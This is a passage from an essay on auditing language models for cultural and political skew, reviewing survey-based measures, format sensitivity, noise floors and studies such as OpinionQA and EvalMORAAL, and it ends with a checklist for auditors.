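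*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) argues that the Jensen–Shannon distance suits GlobalOpinionQA because the answer options generally have no order. But in both sample questions that Durmus and colleagues print, the options run from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with "don't know" at the end. The first formula is the better choice for a relevance scale.

The score still treats all one-point differences alike. A population that always answers 1 would score 0.75 with a model that always answers 2, and so would a population that always answers 5 with a model that always answers 4. But only the first pair disagree about whether dependents are relevant at all. An invariance test depends on the difference between 1 and 2, so an auditor should also report what share of each population, and of the model's answers, falls on the lowest point.

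### Getting a distribution out of a model

Both formulas need a distribution of answers, but a model gives one answer at a time. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA used the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) points out that in models trained to follow instructions, the first-token probabilities often don't match the answer the model goes on to write.

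Sampling written answers avoids this mismatch, but the result then depends on the sampling method. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models with World Values Survey data, using the mean squared difference between answers on a 0–1 scale. On this measure, Britain and the United States differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. A Mistral model that explained its reasoning before answering differed from Americans by 0.022 when Libovický sampled its answers, and by 0.188 when he took only the most probable word at each step. The same model therefore looked either fairly American or much further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans. Taking the most probable words made the match with the United States look worse in all eight comparisons.

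A model can also match a population on each question without matching how its answers are related. In human surveys, people who give one answer tend to give certain others, and Libovický measured how well the models reproduced these links. The Mistral setup with the best match on individual questions was further from Americans on this measure (1.62) than any two human populations were from each other (at most 0.95). *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also recommends checking correlations between answers, in addition to the answers themselves. In a relevance audit, a model might match a population's average ratings for dependents and for marriage without reflecting that the same people care about both.

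### Scores that need no moral view

A score of 0.875 partly reflects chance agreement. A model that picked its answers at random would score 0.775 with population A and 0.625 with population B. Its answers would reflect no view of dependents, but it would appear to resemble A more because A's answers lie nearer the middle of the scale.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, models without instruction training chose every option about equally often. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census responses than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

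Census questions ask about things like sex and health insurance, so it is unsurprising that a language model answers them almost at random. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Again, the models appeared most aligned with the groups whose answers were closest to uniform. A model could therefore appear to resemble moderates only because moderates spread their answers more evenly. Three larger chat models from Meta did not show this pattern before the correction for order, so it may be weaker in more capable systems.

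Models' answers can also tend toward a cross-cultural average. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, asked ten models to answer a 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The resulting country profiles were similar and clustered near the middle of most of the survey's six dimensions, while the real countries' scores were spread out. By raw distance, the models' profiles best matched India's real scores, but those scores are close to the global average, so a model that always gave average answers would also have done well there.

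To correct for this, the team divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country:

deviation ratio = (distance from country to global average) / (distance from models to country)

The United States came first with 1.99, India fell to fourth with 1.02, and Bangladesh came last with 0.59. If both distances average over the six dimensions in the same way, a model that always answered with the global average would score exactly 1 for every country. It would therefore have represented the 15 of 20 countries that scored below 1 more accurately than the tested models did.

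The ratio can also mislead. If a country lies 4 points from the average and a model misses it by 5, the ratio is 0.8. If another country lies 20 points from the average and the model misses it by 15, the ratio is 1.33, although the error is three times as large. An auditor therefore needs both the ratio and the raw distance. Similarly, a model that rates the relevance of almost every feature as 2 or 3 can seem to share the views of any population with moderate ratings.

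### Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's stress test

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most direct criticism of these methods. The researchers tested whether a model's cultural alignment is stable when the format changes, whether alignment on some topics predicts alignment on others, and whether prompts can reliably steer it. The five models they tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

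The first test used 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four ordered options. The researchers reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and separately varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option. Neither change affects the meaning of the question. Yet all five models' answers shifted significantly, often by more than opinion typically varied between countries (the standard deviation across 15 countries was 0.114 on a 0–1 scale).

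The second experiment looked for preferences that a model reveals in a decision. GPT-4o rewrote technology job applications in contrasting cultural tones, for example individualist and collectivist, to give 100 pairs of cover letters for each of six cultural dimensions. The researchers then varied how they asked for a judgment:

- They had the models compare two letters directly or rate each one separately.
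- They asked for two or three sentences of reasoning first, or for a rating alone.
- They used scales with four, five or six points.
- They cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Each of these changes had a significant effect on some dimensions. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, 0.770 on long-term versus short-term orientation, but its effect on attitudes to hierarchy was only 0.015. Changing the length of the scale had effects of 0.088 or less.

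The reported effect sizes should be read with some caution. For changes with two conditions, the published formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. With equal shares, this gives half the ordinary difference, so the survey shifts may be larger than reported. The result can also be above zero when the averages are equal, if the shares are not. This might explain why, in the reasoning experiment, an effect of 0.283 was significant but one of 0.298 was not. The significance tests, which reshuffle the same data, are more reliable than the effect sizes.

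To test whether answers on some topics predict answers on others, the team had the models answer the values survey as people from 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two of the six dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. Agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, once they used most of the dimensions. Some of that rise is automatic, since the full grouping includes the dimensions being compared with it. Data from real people showed much the same pattern, so a few dimensions are a poor guide to the rest for human cultures as well as for models. An auditor therefore can't infer whose relevance judgments a model shares from its resemblance to Americans on religion or work, and has to measure those judgments directly.

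The models also did poorly when the researchers asked them to answer as typical people from 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between the models and real people was 6.14 times the average distance between the people of different countries. With a prompt that software had optimized on half of the questions, the ratio was still 1.94, so on average, people from a foreign country were better proxies for a population than a model playing one of its members.

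In their final experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another. It favored some countries when a four-point scale forced a preference, but chose "no preference" in every comparison of the 11 countries when a five-point scale offered that as the middle option.

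This last result matters most for judgments of moral relevance, because respondents can answer "no preference" to indicate that nationality is irrelevant. A forced choice removes that option, so a slight leaning that only breaks ties, or a quirk of wording, may look like a moral view. But a neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, because a model may have learned that neutrality is the safe reply to a sensitive question and still favor one nationality when it has to choose.

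### What defenders of surveys can say

Khan and colleagues don't call survey methods fundamentally invalid, and they accept that the assumptions they tested may hold in particular circumstances. Defenders can add that human answers also depend on the order and wording of options. The 0.114 benchmark compares a model's format effects with the differences between countries, but comparing them with format effects in people might be fairer. The evidence on this point so far favors the critics. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that formats affect people too, but reports that changing the format often reversed the ranking of models, though it tested only three small ones.

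The steering result is also open to challenge because each country seems to be represented by its average answers, while a model has to choose a whole number. If a country averages 2.5 on a four-point scale, a model will be off by at least half a step, or 0.167 on the 0–1 scale, which already exceeds 0.114. A real person from that country would be off by at least as much. This could account for part of the 1.94 but is unlikely to explain 6.14.

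Averaging can correct for some known distortions, such as order effects. If one order of the options raises a model's score by 0.1 and the reverse order lowers it by 0.1, the mean of the two scores is a reasonable estimate. Averaging does not work for a choice such as whether to offer a neutral option, because the versions with and without it are different questions.

Some defenders prefer forced choices between two options, which seem more stable than rating scales. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) summarize the evidence in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. Preferences in such studies stayed stable across translation into seven languages, rewording and changes of labels, and in one audit 97 percent of choices stayed the same when the order of the options was swapped. The team then had five models make more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a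 Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Country rankings shifted significantly in 37 percent of comparisons between pairs of contexts. The models' broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

A model annotator makes its judgments while writing test cases. If context has this much influence, a questionnaire given in a blank chat may not capture those judgments.

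The best reply to Khan and colleagues is a follow-up study of twelve models, Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). They asked the models ten questions from international values surveys under 30 variants of the instructions, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. Ten of the models could be placed on a two-dimensional cultural map of 88 countries, and all ten landed on the half associated with self-expression, where Western countries cluster. A Western lean therefore remained, even in models from China.

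The exact positions did not. A change from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.41 map units, about as far as the distance between some countries, and another by only 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad also computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeated runs + variation across prompts) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. A high ratio means that the question can't reliably be used to distinguish one model from another. Surveys can still detect a lean that the models share, because the denominator measures how much the models differ. If all twelve gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio high. The ratio also describes a single answer, and averaging over 30 prompts reduces the noise.

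In the study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about homosexuality and abortion, and an Arabic-focused model refused a question about national pride. Counting refusals as stable answers would have made the models look most consistent on questions they had not answered. The study did not measure Claude Sonnet 4.6's variation across repeated runs, because its interface offered no way to set the random seed. But across different prompts, its answer about homosexuality differed from its first answer 25 times out of 29.

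Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the newest Anthropic model in both of these 2026 studies, and most of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested were much smaller. These results make it unlikely that instability disappeared with the 2024 generation, but they don't show how unstable the most capable systems are.

### Setting a noise floor

An auditor who infers relevance from changed verdicts needs to know how often verdicts change for no reason. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge 2,939 posts about everyday quarrels. They ran each original post three times, and the three verdicts were not all the same in 4 to 13 percent of cases. Surface edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, and retelling the story from a different viewpoint flipped 24.3 percent.

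They conclude that surface edits have effects largely within the noise. But the two figures measure different things. The noise figure counts any disagreement among three runs, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of the original three. Suppose that a model chooses between two verdicts on a post and gives one of them with probability p. Then

chance that three runs disagree = 3p(1 − p)

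chance that a fourth run differs from their majority = p(1 − p)[1 + 4p(1 − p)]

The second chance is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first. The third column below applies that range to the published figures. The result is approximate because the models could choose among five verdicts.

| Model | Three runs disagree | Expected flips with no edit | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint |
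|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

On this comparison, surface edits had an effect beyond noise in three of the four models, the exception being DeepSeek V3. Viewpoint had a clear effect in every model, although the researchers acknowledge that retelling a story can change how deliberate or distant someone's conduct seems.

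Changing the procedure mattered about as much as changing the viewpoint. On a sample of unedited posts, 22.8 percent of verdicts changed when the models had to give an explanation before the verdict, and 22.5 percent changed when the same instructions moved to the system prompt, the part of the input where developers set a model's general behavior. When the models gave free-form advice instead, 55 percent changed. Some of that 55 percent is classification error, since two people who sorted such advice into the five verdicts agreed only 66.1 percent of the time. Among models built to reason at length, 19.4 percent of verdicts changed across procedures.

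The noise also varied by verdict. Edits flipped 54 percent of verdicts that no one was at fault but only 8.9 percent of verdicts that blamed the other party. A single noise floor for a whole benchmark would therefore be too low for its most ambiguous cases, which are often the ones with disputed features. An auditor who uses a new hospital name as a control should test it on the same cases used to test the effect of the three dependents.

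### A minimum set of checks

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the questions, the prompts, the reference populations and the formula. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, as social scientists do. Record the model's version and the date, because developers can change a deployed model without notice.
2. Ask for the model's own judgment in the setting where it worked as an annotator, and again in at least one other setting. Keep its estimates of other people's views in a separate analysis.
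3. Include an answer that plainly means "should make no difference". Run the questions with the options in both orders, with numbers and with text, and with and without reasoning.
4. Sample each answer dozens of times, as Libovický advises, and count refusals separately.
5. Report the Wasserstein-based score for each feature as well as the average, along with the share of answers on the lowest point of the scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, sets three distance measures side by side, which lets readers see whether a result depends on the formula.
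6. Compute the same scores for a respondent who answers at random, for one who always gives the global average, and for the human populations compared with each other. In the worked example, A and B score 0.5 with each other.
7. Check some of the ratings with paired cases. Measure the noise floor by comparing one extra run of the unedited case with the majority of the earlier runs, exactly as for the edited case.
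8. Call the result a skew only if the model stays closer to the same population in every reasonable format, and by more than the random and average respondents do.

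## Survey evidence on demographic and national skew

Published studies rarely run all of these checks, and most test what models judge acceptable rather than what they judge relevant. They can still help an auditor choose which populations to compare. Some models answer like educated, liberal Westerners on some subjects, but several results contradict the usual summary of this research, which is that language models do so in general.

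### Groups within the United States

OpinionQA dates from 2023 and its models are long out of date, but its comparison of base models with models tuned on human feedback is still useful. Four of its nine models were base models, which had only learned to predict text from the internet. OpenAI and AI21 Labs had tuned the other five on human feedback, a process in which people write or rate answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Santurkar and colleagues compared all nine models with 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and politics.

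No model's answers closely matched those of the American public as a whole. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's most advanced tuned models leaned toward liberals, high earners, well-educated people, and people who had no religion or one other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. The table gives opinion alignment scores for two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-003.

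| Group | Base model | Tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model's answers matched every group's less closely than the base model's had, including liberals', though the drop was smaller for liberals and the rich. This is partly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, while every real group contains people who disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of 99 percent, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion. When they compared its answers with only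 the most common answers in each group, they were close to those of liberals and moderates.

The skew by income is slight. With the tuned model, the richest group scored 0.016 higher than the poorest, while with the base model, the poorest scored 0.024 higher than the richest. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and answer orders and reported that the results held.

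The tuned models did not all lean the same way. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals and to the highest earners. The smallest tuned model was slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals, and AI21's tuned model was closest to moderates and low earners, as the base models were.

All nine models matched some groups poorly, among them people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and those who often attend religious services. The models' leanings also changed with the subject. On religion, the two models that leaned liberal overall gave answers closer to those of conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group closest to a model overall was also the closest on 39 to 62 percent of topics, depending on the model. An auditor therefore can't tell from a model's overall liberal leaning how it leans on a case about religious duty.

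### Political slant and a model's makers

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) measured political slant without a questionnaire to test whether a model's politics follow those of the country and company that built it. *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study, and Dolan (2026) describes the published version in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

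The team asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and thinkers born after 1850, in each of the six official languages of the United Nations. They then had each model rate, on a five-point scale, how positively each of its own descriptions portrayed the person. They also tagged each person with political themes, such as human rights or market regulation, to see which themes went with favorable descriptions.

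Western models gave more positive portraits of people associated with human rights, inclusivity and civic-mindedness. Chinese models favored people associated with state stability and economic control and were more critical of Chinese dissidents, while models from Arabic-speaking countries often favored supporters of free markets. A left-right scale would miss some of these differences. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) treats the contrast between democracy and authoritarianism as a separate dimension of political bias.

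Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favored progressive and environmentalist figures, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned toward conservative nationalism. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen had a more international outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Tijl De Bie, who led the research group, told Dolan that each effect may be fairly small on its own.

Describing a politician is closer to what people ask chatbots to do than answering a poll is, which is a strength of the design. But each model graded its own text, so differences in what the models count as positive could affect the comparison. A first version appeared in October 2024, so the findings probably describe older models than the journal's date suggests.

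These results seem to conflict with Nguyen and Ahmad's map of values, on which even Chinese models fell in the half where Western countries cluster. But both can be true, because a model can answer like a Westerner about divorce and like a Chinese official about dissidents. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's experiments gave good reason not to infer a model's answers on one topic from its answers on the other. An auditor who adds a Chinese model as a second annotator may get more varied judgments about politics but not about family life.

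### Estimates of other people's values

GlobalOpinionQA, from 2023, was an early comparison of a language model's answers with those of people in different countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues found that their model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

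In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026), Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested how accurately models estimate people's moral values. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries who had rated the statements of the MFQ-2, which measures six values (Dolan, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, 2026). The team weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex.

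They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers, a total consistent with six model versions rating 36 statements for 48 countries. They ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The direction of the error also depended on the value. Estimates for Western countries tended to be too high on care and authority, while estimates for most countries were too low on equality and purity, especially in less Westernized regions.

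To measure the total error for a country, the team used the Euclidean distance between the model's six estimates (m) and the six human averages (h):

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

If a model is 0.5 too high on care, 0.5 too low on purity and right about everything else, the errors cancel out in the average, but the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. The distance therefore shows how wrong the model is about a country, but only the signed differences show whether it makes people look more or less moral. The distance was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. In the conference abstract *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) single out the Middle East.

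The team had first asked the models about Moroccans and Indonesians in English, which could have skewed the results. They therefore collected new data from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations. The team found the same pattern using a second framework, morality as cooperation, with data from 63 countries in 29 languages. This framework describes morality as seven ways of cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery.

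Differences in how people use rating scales might explain some of the gap. If Nigerians choose 5 where equally committed Canadians choose 4, the Nigerian average will be higher, and a model that doesn't reproduce this habit would appear to underestimate Nigerians' moral commitment. The second framework does not rule this out, because people may carry the habit from one questionnaire to another. But the habit would affect all six values in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why the errors differed so much between care and purity.

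The main sample also came from the internet, so it may contain too many educated and globally connected people. Weighting by age and sex does not correct for education. If online respondents in Morocco care less about purity than other Moroccans do, the models' true error for the country is larger than reported.

None of this shows which values the models express in their own answers. A model could underestimate how much Nigerians care about purity and still rate purity highly itself. The results of Zewail and colleagues therefore matter to an audit mainly when someone proposes to replace human reviewers, such as a panel of Nigerians, with a model.

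### High correlations and a regional gap

The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable they find acts such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) had 20 models estimate the average answers on 19 such topics in 55 countries. For each country and topic, the model had to recall the local norms, reason about them and give a score from −1 to 1. Claude 3 Opus did best, with a correlation of 0.90 between its scores and the survey, and GPT-4o reached 0.89. Averaged over all models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world.

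A correlation of 0.90 suggests excellent knowledge of other cultures, but a model could do well while knowing nothing about any country. Most publics condemn bribery more strongly than divorce, so the topic alone predicts much of the answer. If a model gave every country the global average for each topic, its correlation with the survey would be

r = √(share of the variation that lies between topics)

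If differences between topics made up 64 percent of the variation, this model would score 0.80. The correlations in *EvalMORAAL* need to be compared with this baseline to determine how much information the models contain about individual countries.

The regional gap needs a similar check, because correlations also depend on how much the true answers vary. If a model's estimates are the true values plus random errors, then

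r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true values and e is the typical error. With an error of 0.28 everywhere, a region with a spread of 0.40 would get a correlation of 0.82, and a region with a spread of 0.22 would get 0.62. A public that condemns nearly everything on the list would have a small spread, so the models could look worse there without making larger errors. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Zewail and colleagues found larger errors outside the West with a distance measure that does not have this problem.

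The models' errors were largest on questions about violence. Even for the best group of models, the average error was 0.41 on political violence and 0.37 on wife beating, compared with 0.18 on tax cheating. On the survey's ten-point scale, these errors are about 1.8, 1.7 and 0.8 points. The researchers coded missing answers as neutral, which pulls a country's average toward the middle if many of its people refused to answer.

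An earlier study from the same university shows how much the procedure matters. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) used the same survey but asked GPT-4o for a single rating, without the reasoning steps. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.50, lower than the older GPT-3.5's 0.54. In *EvalMORAAL*, the two models scored 0.89 and 0.70, respectively. Reasoning can't account for all of the change, because *EvalMORAAL* also reports a correlation of 0.80 for GPT-4o from the probabilities of short statements, without reasoning. According to the earlier paper, OpenAI's interface did not give access to such probabilities, so it is unclear how comparable the figures are.

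Several studies also report that models make countries look too similar. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. They calculated those scores from differences in log-probabilities, which are not obviously on the same scale as survey ratings, so the variances may not be comparable. Their comparison across topics avoids this problem. The models' scores did not vary most on the topics where countries disagreed most in the survey, and the correlation was slightly negative for all five models. However, the models were old and very small, with fewer than a billion parameters each.

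### What models answer in other languages

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, collected a model's own answers instead of its estimates of other people's. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 13 questions that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study share. They used the languages that interviewers had used in each country, but didn't name the country. They asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers.

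The answers varied considerably by language, but the variation did not reproduce the differences between populations. The match was best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Compared with the survey, WEIRD and other countries came out closer to each other, while distances within each of the two groups stayed the same or grew slightly. The pattern differed between four kinds of question:

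| Questions | gpt-4o-mini's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Civic honesty: false benefit claims, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribes | Stricter than people in most countries, and nearly the same in every language |
| Personal and bioethical: homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Within the range typical of WEIRD countries, with the largest gaps elsewhere |
| Public order: death penalty, suicide, prostitution | No consistent direction in WEIRD countries, and disputed elsewhere |
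| Political violence (one question) | More permissive than people, with larger differences between countries |

The model's convergence on WEIRD values therefore comes mainly from the five personal and bioethical questions. On civic honesty, the model rated almost everything as wrong, which differs from the views of most populations, WEIRD or not. On political violence, people in every country gave low ratings, while many of the model's answers fell near the middle of the scale.

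The paper contradicts itself on two points. Its results section describes the model as more restrictive than non-WEIRD publics on the personal questions, while its discussion implies that the model is more permissive. The discussion must be right if the rest of the paper is, because people in WEIRD countries accept these acts more than others do and the model's answers fall within the WEIRD range. On public order, the results section reports that the model was consistently more permissive than non-WEIRD publics, but the discussion reports no strong distortion along cultural lines. It is safer to draw no conclusion from the three public-order questions.

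The design also builds in some of the convergence. Each language has one set of answers, and a country's score is an average weighted by the languages of its interviews. In Kenya, 86 percent of the interviews were in English and 14 percent in Swahili, so

score for Kenya = 0.86 × (English answer) + 0.14 × (Swahili answer)

Australia's score is the English answer, and Kenya's will be nearly the same no matter what the model has learned about Kenyans. Egypt, Iraq, Morocco and four other countries share a single set of Arabic answers. This reflects a real problem for users, since a Kenyan who writes in English gets the same answers as an Australian. But part of the convergence comes from shared languages, and even a model that adapted perfectly to each language would show it.

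Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language, and also asked for the models' own answers. These answers differed between languages, whereas they should have been much the same if English dominated the models' moral outlook. The size and direction of the differences depended on the model. Aksoy concludes that models do not simply impose English norms on other languages.

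All four models scored higher on loyalty and purity in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese, although psychologists often associate both values with non-WEIRD societies. GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.47 on purity in the first group of languages and 3.21 in the second. But it scored higher on authority in the second group (3.81 against 3.59). The grouping is rough, since it counts Russian and Spanish as WEIRD languages even though most Spanish speakers live in Latin America.

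Aksoy compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. The models' answers were closest to people's, and most consistent with one another, in English, and further from people's in Arabic and Japanese. The many significant differences are weaker evidence than they look, because 100 runs of one model are not like 100 separate people, and with so many runs even a small difference will pass a significance test. Still, the study and Vicario and colleagues' results together make it hard to argue that writing to a model in a population's language will lead it to adopt that population's values.

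### Results against the usual picture

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest exception to the liberal lean. Language models scored higher than politically moderate Americans on authority, loyalty and purity, the moral foundations that conservatives emphasize more than progressives do.

Pellert and colleagues tested relatives of BERT, an early language model, that developers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They presented each questionnaire item with its possible responses and recorded the probability the model gave each one. They left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT because the output of these models is partly random and depends on the order of examples, and because a company may filter it without disclosing this. The models they tested are quite unlike today's chatbots, so the result is poor evidence about how those would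 respond. It does show that training on text written by people can produce a profile that is not liberal, consistent with the OpinionQA results for base models.

Some countries are also exceptions. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries. The models' answers generally matched human answers well for European countries and worst for Japan, even though Japan is rich and highly educated. One version of Qwen was very close to South Africans, and another to Nigerians. Larger models were not consistently better, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had the best average match.

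Münker reports the errors as mean differences of up to 4.3. The largest possible mean difference on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4, so the figures must combine several values or use another unit, and only their order is informative.

He concludes that models flatten moral differences between cultures. The assigned country made a significant difference on only 2 of the 36 statements for one Mistral model, but on 34 for the small Qwen model. Flattening is therefore common but not universal, and an auditor has to check for it in the model that wrote the test.

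### Where the skew might come from

Researchers usually suggest three sources of the skew: a model's training text, the people whose feedback shapes it, and its developer's decisions. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models, which differ in all three.

The base models tested with OpinionQA give the best evidence of the effect of training text, because they had no human feedback. Their answers already resembled those of some groups more than others. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the models learned from similar samples of the internet and so imitate similar groups of writers. If so, text alone produced a lean toward moderates with low incomes, and the liberal lean of some later models must have another source.

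Comparing languages provides a second kind of evidence. Buyl and colleagues found that the same model can give different answers in Chinese and English, which differences between developers can't explain. The gap could come from the Chinese and English text in the training data, or from feedback, if the people who supplied it worked mostly in English and their influence carried over only partly into Chinese.

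In Zewail and colleagues' data, the estimates seemed more accurate for countries with more press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press might produce more text, or more honest text, about what people value. But countries with a free press also tend to be rich, Western and well represented online, so the correlation can't separate the effect of press freedom from the effects of these other traits.

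The main evidence that human feedback may have caused the lean is that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the workers who gave feedback on an earlier model, InstructGPT. According to demographics OpenAI published, those workers were mostly young and college-educated, many were white or Southeast Asian, and almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that these workers caused the lean, since the data and workers behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

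Their own results limit the explanation further. The base models also matched people over 65 poorly, although no feedback workers had influenced them, so a shortage of older workers can't be the original cause. AI21's tuned model kept the profile of a base model, which suggests that feedback does not always push a model toward liberal opinions. Who gives the feedback and what instructions they receive may matter more than the technique. Atari suggested to Dolan that the patterns reflect both the training data and how companies make chatbots appropriate for public use.

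The contrast between Gemini and Grok is the strongest sign that developers' choices matter, because both models come from American companies. But each company chooses its training text, feedback workers and rules for sensitive subjects, and Buyl and colleagues compared only the resulting models. To separate the effects of these choices, a researcher would have to train copies of one base model on feedback from different populations and leave everything else unchanged.

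An auditor can measure a skew without knowing its cause, but the cause affects how far the measurement applies. If the skew comes from feedback, it could change whenever a company retunes its model, even if the training text stays the same. If it comes from the training text, models from competing companies may share it, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a feature is morally irrelevant.

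### From acceptability to relevance

Hardly any of these studies measured relevance judgments. OpinionQA recorded opinions on public issues, and Buyl and colleagues measured how favorably models portray people. *EvalMORAAL* and the study by Vicario and colleagues measured judgments of whether acts are acceptable. Aksoy, Münker, and Zewail and colleagues (in their main survey) used the MFQ-2, which has no relevance items. Pellert and colleagues used the original questionnaire, half of which measures relevance, but a single score for purity combines both halves.

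Acceptability ratings still offer some evidence of what people consider morally relevant, but high ratings are stronger evidence than low ones. Suppose that patient B in the kidney case is divorced. People who think divorce is always justifiable have no obvious reason to hold it against B, so they will probably call it irrelevant. Those who think it is never justifiable might count it against B, or they might still believe that a hospital should ignore it. A population's low rating for divorce therefore shows only that its members could disagree with the "irrelevant" label, and researchers would have to ask them to find out whether they do.

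The same reasoning shows where to look first in a test that a language model wrote. Vicario and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini's answers were closest to WEIRD values on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. A model with that outlook might well add a character's divorce or sexual orientation to a case as an irrelevant detail, just as GPT-4o added such details or left them in place when it edited the story of Nguyen and his grandmother. But gpt-4o-mini's strictness about bribes and tax cheating gives no reason to expect it to treat a character's dishonesty as irrelevant.

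## Evidence on particular features, from age and sex to dependents

Someone who disapproves of divorce may still want a hospital to ignore it. To find out whether a feature affects a decision, researchers have to include it in one and see whether the decision changes. Several groups have done this with both people and language models, mostly by asking whom a self-driving car should spare or who should get a kidney.

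### Reading relevance from a paired choice

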